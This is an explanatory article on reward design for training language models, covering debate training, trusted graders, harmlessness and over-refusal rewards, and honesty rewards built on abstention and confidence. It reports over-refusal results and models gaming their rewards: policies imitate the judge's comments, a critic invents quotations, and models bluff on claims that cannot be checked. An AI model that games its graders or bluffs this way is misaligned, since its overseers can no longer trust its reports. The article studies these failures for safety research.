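In debate training, a second player looks for mistakes that the judge might miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdict supplies the reward). They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of debate training and used them only to measure true accuracy.

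One player, Alice, writes a solution. The other, Bob, reads it and writes a short critique. A judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The judge does this eight times. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's is the remainder, so if six verdicts favour Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Both players are the same policy with different instructions, and training improves it in both roles. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept fixed during training.

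Without Bob, the policy's accuracy rose to 72.6 percent and then fell while its reward kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered

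(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

or about 45 percent of the gap between the single judge and the true answers. That is a gain of only about two percentage points at the peak. The stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge sooner. Debate slowed the exploitation, and letting Alice reply to Bob slowed it further. With these replies, accuracy almost matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, sped up exploitation.

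The critic, Bob, can exploit the judge too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that in early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote long critiques and won almost every round, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but Bob still used capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because users receive only Alice's solution. The word limit is a more serious weakness because it may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

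### Would debate work without an answer key?

Kenton and colleagues call this the most critical open question about their method. In mathematics, a critic can point to a faulty step and the judge can recalculate it. Some errors in open-ended advice can be checked in a similar way. Bob could object that water doesn't flush out warfarin, and a judge with enough medical knowledge could confirm this even though no criterion mentions it. A judge without that knowledge would have to choose between two confident claims. If physicians disagree about whether a reply asked for enough context, Bob has no definite error to point to, and the reward may go to whichever player is more persuasive.

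Persuading a judge of the truth proved difficult even in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues trained a model called Bob on the true answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. It improved slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming and logic tasks. Compared with letting one model argue its case alone, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five model combinations and did not help with the other two. It helped only when the critic had an advantage the judge could use. Kenton and colleagues also describe a study by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections.

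All these tasks have answers, but for tasks without them, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. Liu and colleagues' policies fooled a judge of that kind, so success on such a test would be weaker evidence than the result in mathematics. Debate is a promising way to expose factual mistakes, but there is little reason yet to expect it to settle questions of judgment.

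### Bringing in a trusted check

A developer may have a reliable grader that is too expensive to use at every step. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested using such a grader occasionally, by alternating between a perfect grader and one with a deliberate error.

Using the perfect grader once every ten steps was enough for most runs that would have plateaued to improve later instead. Once the policy always uses the polite word that earns a reward, the faulty grader has no further effect. The policy then learns only from the steps with the perfect grader, and it learns to do the sums correctly.

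The programming word, which had made training collapse, was harder to deal with. Using a perfect grader every ten steps only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took a perfect grader every two steps. In most cases the policy kept using the word that triggered the error but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Each step involved 256 responses, so over 500 steps, checking every ten steps takes 12,800 trusted verdicts and checking every two steps takes 64,000. For arithmetic, a program can supply these with almost no computation. For medical replies, physicians would need to read that many responses, and they would disagree about some of them. A developer also wouldn't know in advance how often to check, because that depends on an error nobody has found yet.

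### Judge error, rubric omission or neither

Fixing a judge's mistakes and filling gaps in a rubric are different tasks, and few of these remedies attempt both.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Tested outside mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric dropout | Neither directly; makes both harder to exploit | Yes, in medicine and science |
| New criteria during training | Rubric omission | Yes, on general and science questions |
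| Attacking and repairing rubrics before training | Rubric omission | Yes, including chat and safety |
| Criteria against known tricks | Both, but only for known tricks | Yes, on following instructions |
| Extracting values for a program to check | Judge error | Yes, on questions about images |
| Separate scores for content and evidence | Judge error, and some omissions | Yes, in medicine |
| Debate | Judge error; possibly omissions | Code and logic, but not in the DeepMind training runs |
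| Occasional trusted checks | Whatever the trusted grader can detect | No, only arithmetic |

Debate and trusted checks have the clearest evidence of how they affect true accuracy, but their training experiments were limited to mathematics. Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to measure improvement with another judge. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no remedy that had proved effective against random, systematic and exploitable errors alike.

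## Can harmlessness be made into a checkable reward?

A model can fail at harmlessness by helping with a dangerous request or by declining a safe one, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. Researchers call the second failure *over-refusal*. Training that rewards refusals can easily increase over-refusal, so a reward for harmlessness has to discourage both errors.

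### Rewarding a refusal phrase

The simplest attempt treats a refusal like the right answer to a sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, give every training prompt a label, harmful or benign. The policy first reasons in writing about whether the request is safe, then gives a final answer. A rule-based grader searches that answer for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The reward is

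harmful prompt: R = r_f × F + r_a × V

benign prompt: R = r_f × F − r_a × V + H

F is 1 if the response has the required format, and V is 1 if the grader finds a refusal phrase; otherwise each is 0. The constants r_f and r_a set their weights. A separate reward model scores helpfulness, and each score is converted into an advantage, as in GRPO. H equals that advantage if it is positive and the response isn't a refusal, and 0 otherwise, so a mediocre response to a benign prompt still earns more than a refusal. The formula does not grade the reasoning.

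Zhang and colleagues trained three small chat models with PPO for fewer than 200 steps. They tested them on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safety training), on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and on grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered | Change in mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 |
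| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 |

Undisguised harmful requests rarely succeeded even before training. On one set of them, the success rate was 1.9 to 6.1 percent before training and at most 0.3 percent afterward. Over-refusal fell in the two smaller models and rose in the largest. General knowledge scores fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points.

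The jailbreak figures may be too favourable. To count successful attacks, the researchers applied the refusal rule first and then Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. If any response containing a refusal phrase counted as safe, as this order suggests, the test had the same weakness as the training reward.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, retested AlphaAlign on reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. At 7 billion parameters, AlphaAlign raised the share of safe responses to plain harmful requests from 52.1 to 86.6 percent. Ordinary GRPO, with a judge deciding whether each response was safe, reached 92.0 percent. AlphaAlign also lowered the average score on five tests of general ability from 65.5 to 60.0.

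### What a label and a phrase leave out

AlphaAlign's safety reward depends on the prompt's label and a phrase in the answer, not on the harm the answer would do. Four invented cases, which set r_a to 1 and omit the format and helpfulness terms, show when this matters.

| Request | Response | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a nerve gas | A refusal phrase and nothing else | Harmful | +1 |
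| How to make a nerve gas | A refusal phrase, then a recipe | Harmful | +1 |
| How burglars open locked doors | Which locks are weak, in general terms, and how to replace them | Harmful | 0 |
| How much warfarin is dangerous | A refusal phrase and nothing else | Harmful or benign | +1 or −1 |

The clean refusal gets the correct reward. The refusal with a recipe is a serious false positive, but a stricter rule could fix it by requiring the refusal phrase to be the whole answer.

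No such rule helps with the burglary question. The general account of weak locks earns 0, the same reward a step-by-step guide to picking them would earn. If another response in the group is a refusal, training penalizes the safe answer and the dangerous one equally.

The same question about warfarin could come from someone whose mother has taken her tablets twice or from someone who wants to poison her. A refusal would also read the same in both cases, so the text alone doesn't show whether refusing was right. The person who labelled the prompt decided that before the policy wrote its response.

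Some of the same researchers later replaced the phrase check with a model that judges whether the answer is safe, while keeping the labels (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-ReSET*). An answer scores 1 if it is safe and does not refuse a benign prompt, and 0 otherwise. The nerve gas recipe now scores 0 and the general account of locks scores 1. But a curt refusal of the burglary question also scores 1, so the reward does not favor the more useful reply. Scoring for the warfarin question still depends on its label.

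### Checking the answer against a written policy

OpenAI had tried a more detailed check before AlphaAlign. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from a policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for someone considering self-harm, for instance) or compliance. They break the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it apologises, criticises the user or provides any part of what the user asked for. A language model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true, and the total reward is

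R = R_helpful + Σ w_i × φ_i

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness alone. A program sets the weights w_i so that the total ranks example responses in the order the policy requires.

The researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, which they used to improve the grader's instructions. The largest model they tried as the grader marked 93.6 percent of the statements correctly, and the smallest marked 43.8 percent.

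Members of the team then compared three large models without knowing which was which:

| Training data or reward | Responses with no disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules gave the best balance, with an F1 score of 97.1 compared with 91.7 for training on human comparisons. But the model trained on human comparisons was safer on a public set of unsafe prompts, where 99.8 percent of its responses contained no disallowed content, compared with 96.0 percent for the rule-trained model.

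In the first run with human comparisons, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation and got a "perfect" safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the annotators' data, in which only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad response. In another experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. A rule is easier to correct than a set of human preferences because a change to the grader's instructions takes effect immediately.

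Mu and colleagues' rules would catch the refusal followed by a recipe, because they check separately for disallowed content. They would still penalize the general account of weak locks if the policy called for a refusal, because the account provides part of what the user asked for.

In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the judge has access to the written safety policy. Developers add the relevant rules to each prompt, have a model reason about them before it answers, and keep the responses that the judge approves. They then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to imitate those responses, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to supply a reward.

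OpenAI used this method to train its "o-series" reasoning models. It reports that o1 balanced resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models did. Those models differ from o1 in many ways, including how much they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the judge a policy.

### Grading the output instead of the decision to refuse

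Deliberative alignment still taught models to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this choice can depend on how a request is worded. They asked OpenAI's o3 two questions about igniting a firework composition from a distance. Both requested the same technical values, but one was phrased like an engineering exercise and the other more like a plan. The model answered the first in detail and refused the second.

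Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to grade what the response contains. One model scores its safety s from 0 to 1 under the written policy, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safer alternative. With invented scores, the earlier cases look like this:

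| Response | s | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal to explain nerve gas | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Refusal, then a recipe | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| General account of weak locks | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Warfarin: signs of overdose and whom to call, but no lethal amount | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The safe partial answers now earn the most, and the warfarin reply is useful to the worried relative without helping the poisoner much. Because the scores are multiplied, a refusal with no helpfulness would earn 0, the same as the recipe. The method therefore relies on the judge giving a clear refusal some credit for helpfulness.

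Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment that varied only the safety training, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Answers to malicious requests were about as safe overall, though slightly less safe when the request was about illegal activity. Their helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that rise follows from the definition of helpfulness, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2.

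Human reviewers provide better evidence, because they never saw OpenAI's policy. They compared pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each pair. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. The share of responses they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

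The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 is a stronger model overall, so its safety training doesn't explain the whole difference. In the controlled experiment on these prompts, the safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart and more helpful.

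Grading the output still requires judgment. OpenAI's policy now forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A judge has to predict from the text whether an answer would do this, because any harm comes only after someone uses it. Intent still counts too, so if a user says "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to others.

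### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

None of these rewards specifies how a model should reason about a doubtful request. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored what a harmful answer would involve in their reasoning, and when they did, their final answers tended to be harmful.

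They therefore rewarded a policy for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then answering safely. They hoped that thinking a request through would help the policy tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous. On harmful prompts, the two rewards are

r_reasoning = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

r_answer = 1 − M(answer)

where M is the highest score that OpenAI's moderation classifier gives the text in any category of harm. The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive for extreme content. On harmless prompts, the reward is a helpfulness score.

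Adding the two rewards didn't work. Suppose one response has a harm score of 0.30 for its reasoning and 0.25 for its answer, while another has scores of 0.05 and 0. Both responses earn a total reward of 1.05, although only the second answer is fully safe. In training, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness fell. When Kim and Kumar skipped responses whose answers were already as safe as possible, the reasoning became less harmful instead. The method worked when they calculated separate advantages for the two parts, so that r_reasoning affected only the reasoning and r_answer affected only the answer.

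The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless but suspicious-sounding requests. Training with the rewards added together gave 0.910, and rewarding only the answer gave 0.892. The measure is a quadratic mean, √((a² + b²) / 2), so two unequal rates score slightly higher than two equal rates with the same average. A model with rates of 1.0 and 0.8 would score 0.906, while one with 0.9 on both would score 0.900. The small differences between the methods are therefore weak evidence about over-refusal in particular.

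Kim and Kumar also replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text. SEAR's answers then scored 0.901 for safety on one set of prompts, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answers. The classifier that supplied the training reward also graded this test.

Sun and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of harmful reasoning. They want it to be as harmless as the answer, because users may be able to read it. Their method, SAVeR², adds four scores for each harmful prompt:

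R = R_reasoning + R_harmless + R_consistent + R_useful

Sun and colleagues reward an explicit safety assessment in the reasoning, the absence of malicious content anywhere in the response, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and constructive advice. They call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns every score using guidance that another model wrote for each prompt, so in practice the method is close to grading against a rubric.

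To protect general ability, they also train on mathematics, code and other subjects, and adjust any safety update that would make the model worse at them. For example, if the safety update is (1, −1) and the reasoning update is (0, 1), the two conflict in the second coordinate, and removing the conflict leaves a safety update of (1, 0). For small enough steps, the adjusted update doesn't reduce performance on the reasoning tasks used in training.

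On the 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, average safety across several tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while GRPO with a single safety verdict reached 78.7. General ability stayed almost the same, at 64.8 compared with 65.5. Each of the three safety rewards that Sun and colleagues removed in turn made a difference:

| Rewards used | Safe responses to jailbreaks | Combined safety of reasoning and answer |
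|---|---|---|
| All four | 98.4% | 78.0 |
| Without the safety assessment | 89.6% | 52.1 |
| Without the penalty for malicious content | 66.4% | 46.1 |
| Without consistency | 93.2% | 47.9 |

The consistency reward mattered much more for the combined measure than for resistance to jailbreaks, as one would expect if it mainly improves the reasoning. The method also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, where the reasoning score rose from 38.0 to 73.0 and the general-knowledge score fell by 1.3 points.

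Over-refusal was harder to control. After training without benign prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests across three tests. Adding benign prompts, with rewards for recognising them as safe and answering well, cut this to 22.3 percent but also lowered safety from 99.0 to 96.1 percent. That is a good trade-off, but over-refusal remained well above the original model's 4.7 percent.

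### Where labels and judges disagree

Checkable safety rewards work well on plainly dangerous requests, where almost everyone would want the same refusal. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. When training also included a helpfulness reward on other prompts, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7 percent to at most 3.3 percent. Over-refusal is also fairly easy to measure on clearly safe requests, because a grader only has to recognise a refusal.

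Labels become less reliable near the boundary between safe and harmful requests. Mu and colleagues found that human labels matched automatic ones on 96 percent of the prompts automatically marked for a sympathetic refusal, 90 percent of those marked for a brief refusal, and only 85 percent of those marked as safe to answer. With a reward like AlphaAlign's, every disputed label would reverse the reward for a refusal. Yuan and colleagues also call intent "relatively subjective" and say their classifier labelled some arguably ambiguous requests as malicious.

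Judges of the answer make mistakes too. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev rated 30 safe with at least 93 percent confidence. It never rated a harmless response harmful with that much confidence. Llama Guard 3 also confidently rated 15 of those 30 safe, when about three would be expected if the two judges' errors were independent.

Lee and colleagues checked whether training pushed the policy towards these blind spots. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses are harmful at first and the judge confidently passes four of them. Later, six are harmful and the judge confidently passes two. Missed harm has halved, but its share of all harm has risen from 10 to 33 percent. Missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. Its share of all harm rose in most of the 11.

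When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to a yes or no before using it as the reward, the amount of missed harm rose in both runs. Rounding gives a response with a 49 percent chance of being harmful the same reward as one with a 1 percent chance, which probably explains part of the increase. Another model, Qwen3Guard, measured the missed harm in these comparisons, and it may miss some of the same harms as Jev.

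Raising Jev's confidence threshold to 99 percent would cut the share of harmful responses that it confidently passes from 11.2 to 1.9 percent, but a stronger judge would then have to check 63 percent of all responses, and that judge might not help much. Human annotators found ten harmful responses from late in training that Jev had confidently passed, and no language model Lee and colleagues tried, including leading ones, caught more than one of them.

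## Can honesty be made into a checkable reward?

Truthfulness is agreement between a statement and the world. Honesty is agreement between a statement and what the speaker believes. An answer key can check only truthfulness. If a model says that a historian was born on 3 March and the key agrees, the statement is true, but the key doesn't show whether the model had learned the date or guessed it. A guess stated as fact is dishonest even if it turns out to be right, while a model that repeats a wrong date it learned from a faulty web page is being honest. (A model's "belief" here means roughly what its internal calculations treat as true, including how likely its own answer is to be right.)

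Nobody can write a model's beliefs into an answer key, so developers reward behaviour an honest model would show, such as admitting ignorance or reporting its own failures.

### The arithmetic of "I don't know"

*Abstention* is saying "I don't know" instead of answering. Suppose the policy has a chance q of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, answering earns q on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is never worse, however small q is. Under GRPO, if seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is a correct guess, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and nothing changes, so training sometimes reinforces guessing but never discourages it.

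A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error earns −c, answering pays on average only when

q − c(1 − q) > 0, that is, when q > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and an error earns −c. With c = 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 percent with c = 3 and 90 percent with c = 9. Designers can create the same incentive without negative rewards by giving 1 for a correct answer, c/(1 + c) for abstaining, and 0 for an error. The two schemes give the same advantages under GRPO because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

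Setting the penalty c requires a judgment, beyond the arithmetic, about how much worse an error is than no answer, given how the answer will be used. A wrong dose of warfarin calls for a much larger penalty than a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why models state plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinate". They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

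Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow no such patterns. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model that has completed only this stage will invent dates for at least a fifth of birthday questions. This holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

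Later training could correct the habit, but most tests discourage developers from doing so. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, which much of the research on verifiable rewards uses to measure progress. The tenth could give partial credit, though its scale suggested that abstaining might score lower than a "fair" answer containing false statements.

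*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 percent for Grok 4. The researchers then told the models the scoring rule, which was equivalent to a penalty of 1. Under that rule, the check raised every model's score, for instance from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the stated penalty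 was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

These experiments were about tests and involved no training. They show that a developer who chooses between methods by accuracy will reject one that reduces errors. Finding out whether a different reward produces a different model would require training models with different rewards.

### Paying, penalising or ignoring abstention

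In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They compared a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else with a three-way reward that gives 0 for abstaining. They also tested versions that gave +0.5 or −0.5 for abstaining. The results here are for Llama with access to retrieved documents, and the second column applies the same arithmetic as before.

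| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if q exceeds | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| −1, same as an error | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

The abstention rate rises with the reward, as expected from the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, shown in the last column. That score counts an abstention as 0, as the neutral reward does, so the comparison favours it. If a user valued an "I don't know" at more than about a quarter of a right answer, the policy rewarded for abstaining would score higher. The policy penalised for abstaining would score highest only if an abstention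 were about three quarters as bad as an error. The neutral reward is a sensible default, but we can't determine from this experiment how much an abstention is worth.

The policy also seems to have learned which questions it was likely to get wrong. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5 percent of the time and was wrong 15.5 percent of the time, while the policy trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly all of them. When the models had no documents to consult, the training also reduced their right answers. Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen's errors fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent, and its right answers fell from 22.7 to 18.6 percent.

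Wei and colleagues also tried a more elaborate reward. Before training began, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. During training, they gave +1 for abstaining on the unknown questions. This did slightly worse than the plain three-way reward. They suggest the labels went out of date as the policy improved.

Another alternative is to change the labels of the unknown questions to "I don't know" and train the model to imitate those labels. Wei and colleagues trained Llama this way and tested it on grade-school mathematics, which was not part of the training. It abstained on 91.3 percent of the problems and solved 2.4 percent. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6 percent, compared with 83.0 percent before training.

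### Does ordinary training make models less willing to abstain?

The two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention in both models. Without documents, Llama's abstention rate on CRAG questions fell from 15.4 percent to 0, and Qwen's fell from 21.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Training the models to imitate the correct answers, with no reinforcement learning, also brought abstention to 0. Abstention therefore seems to disappear because the training target gives no credit for it, whatever the training method.

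*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes similar evidence from mathematics, a study by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable problems. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal only on them restored the behaviour. This remedy requires knowing in advance which problems have no answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

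An abstention reveals only whether the policy's confidence is above or below a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for a number instead. Their policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure in weather forecasting. Suppose the answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. Claiming certainty earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 on average, claiming 50 percent earns 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and claiming 70 percent earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. No other claim does better than the true chance.

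When the stated confidence equals the true chance p, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property, so a policy could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right earns at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if its stated confidence is 0.

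Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
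|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training with verifiable rewards made the model less overconfident on the trained task, probably because its accuracy rose closer to the confidence it claimed. It made calibration worse on other tasks. The confidence reward improved calibration on both the trained task and the others, with almost no loss of accuracy.

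A model can be well calibrated on average even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62 percent of the time would have no calibration error if it stated 62 percent confidence every time. A better test is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher stated confidence. After confidence training, this figure was about 0.69 on the trained task and 0.68 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. The model trained on correctness alone scored 0.50 on both, so its stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right.

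This reward comes closer to honesty than an answer key does, because the policy scores best by reporting its own chance of success. But success here means that the grader accepts the answer, so if the grader wrongly accepts some kind of false answer, the reward favours high confidence in it. The method also requires a grader that can mark each answer right or wrong, and such a grader is often unavailable outside factual questions.

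### When a checker can confirm only one of two claims

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a case in which the checker can verify only one of the two possible answers. A model classifies a short program as correct or buggy. It can prove "buggy" with a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a computer can confirm the failure by running the program. No test can confirm "correct", because there are always other inputs left to try. Similarly, a judge that reads medical replies can support "this reply contains an error" by quoting a false claim, such as that water flushes out warfarin, but no quotation could establish that a reply contains no errors.

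Suppose the reward pays b for "correct" without any check, r for "buggy" with a working counterexample, and 0 for "buggy" with one that fails. On a program with a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p. In a group of n responses to such a program, k of them bluffs, the average reward is (k × b + (n − k) × p × r) / n. Subtracting it from the average reward for each kind of response gives

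advantage of a bluff = ((n − k) / n) × (b − pr)

advantage of an attempt = (k / n) × (pr − b)

Both kinds of response appear in the group, so the fractions are positive and the sign of pr − b determines which kind training favours. Training favours honest attempts when pr is greater than b, and bluffs when pr is smaller. One of the starting models succeeded in 66 percent of its attempts, so r had to be more than about 1.5 times b for training to favour honest attempts. If b is 1 and r is 1.4, the average reward for an attempt is 0.92, less than the 1 for a bluff, so training teaches the model to bluff even though a successful attempt receives a higher reward.

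(The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would move the threshold, in one of their settings to the point where r equals b.)

Setting b to zero would remove the incentive to bluff, but the model would then get no reward for calling a correct program correct. Rad and colleagues gave a similar rule in their work on grader errors, that training makes a model worse when the grader accepts wrong responses more often than right ones. Here the designers deliberately reward false claims that a program is correct, because they can't tell them from true ones.

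### Testing the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two programming models and a small logic task. Each logic problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a certain conclusion follows. The model can prove "underivable" by listing everything that does follow. A program could also check proofs of "derivable", but the researchers deliberately gave that answer a reward of b without a valid proof, so that it stood in for "correct". The logic task gave them unlimited problems with known answers.

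They also used abstention on grade-school mathematics, where "I don't know" earns the guaranteed reward and answering is the attempt. Here the condition pr > b becomes the earlier one, that the chance of being right must exceed c/(1 + c).

Honesty was measured as the share of buggy programs the model called buggy, the share of underivable conclusions it called underivable, or the share of mathematics problems it tried to answer. A run "survived" if honesty was at least 60 percent at the end and "collapsed" if it was at most 20 percent. The rule predicts that the boundary between collapse and survival is where pr/b equals 1, with p measured before training.

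| Task and starting model | p | Highest pr/b where all runs collapsed | Lowest pr/b where all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
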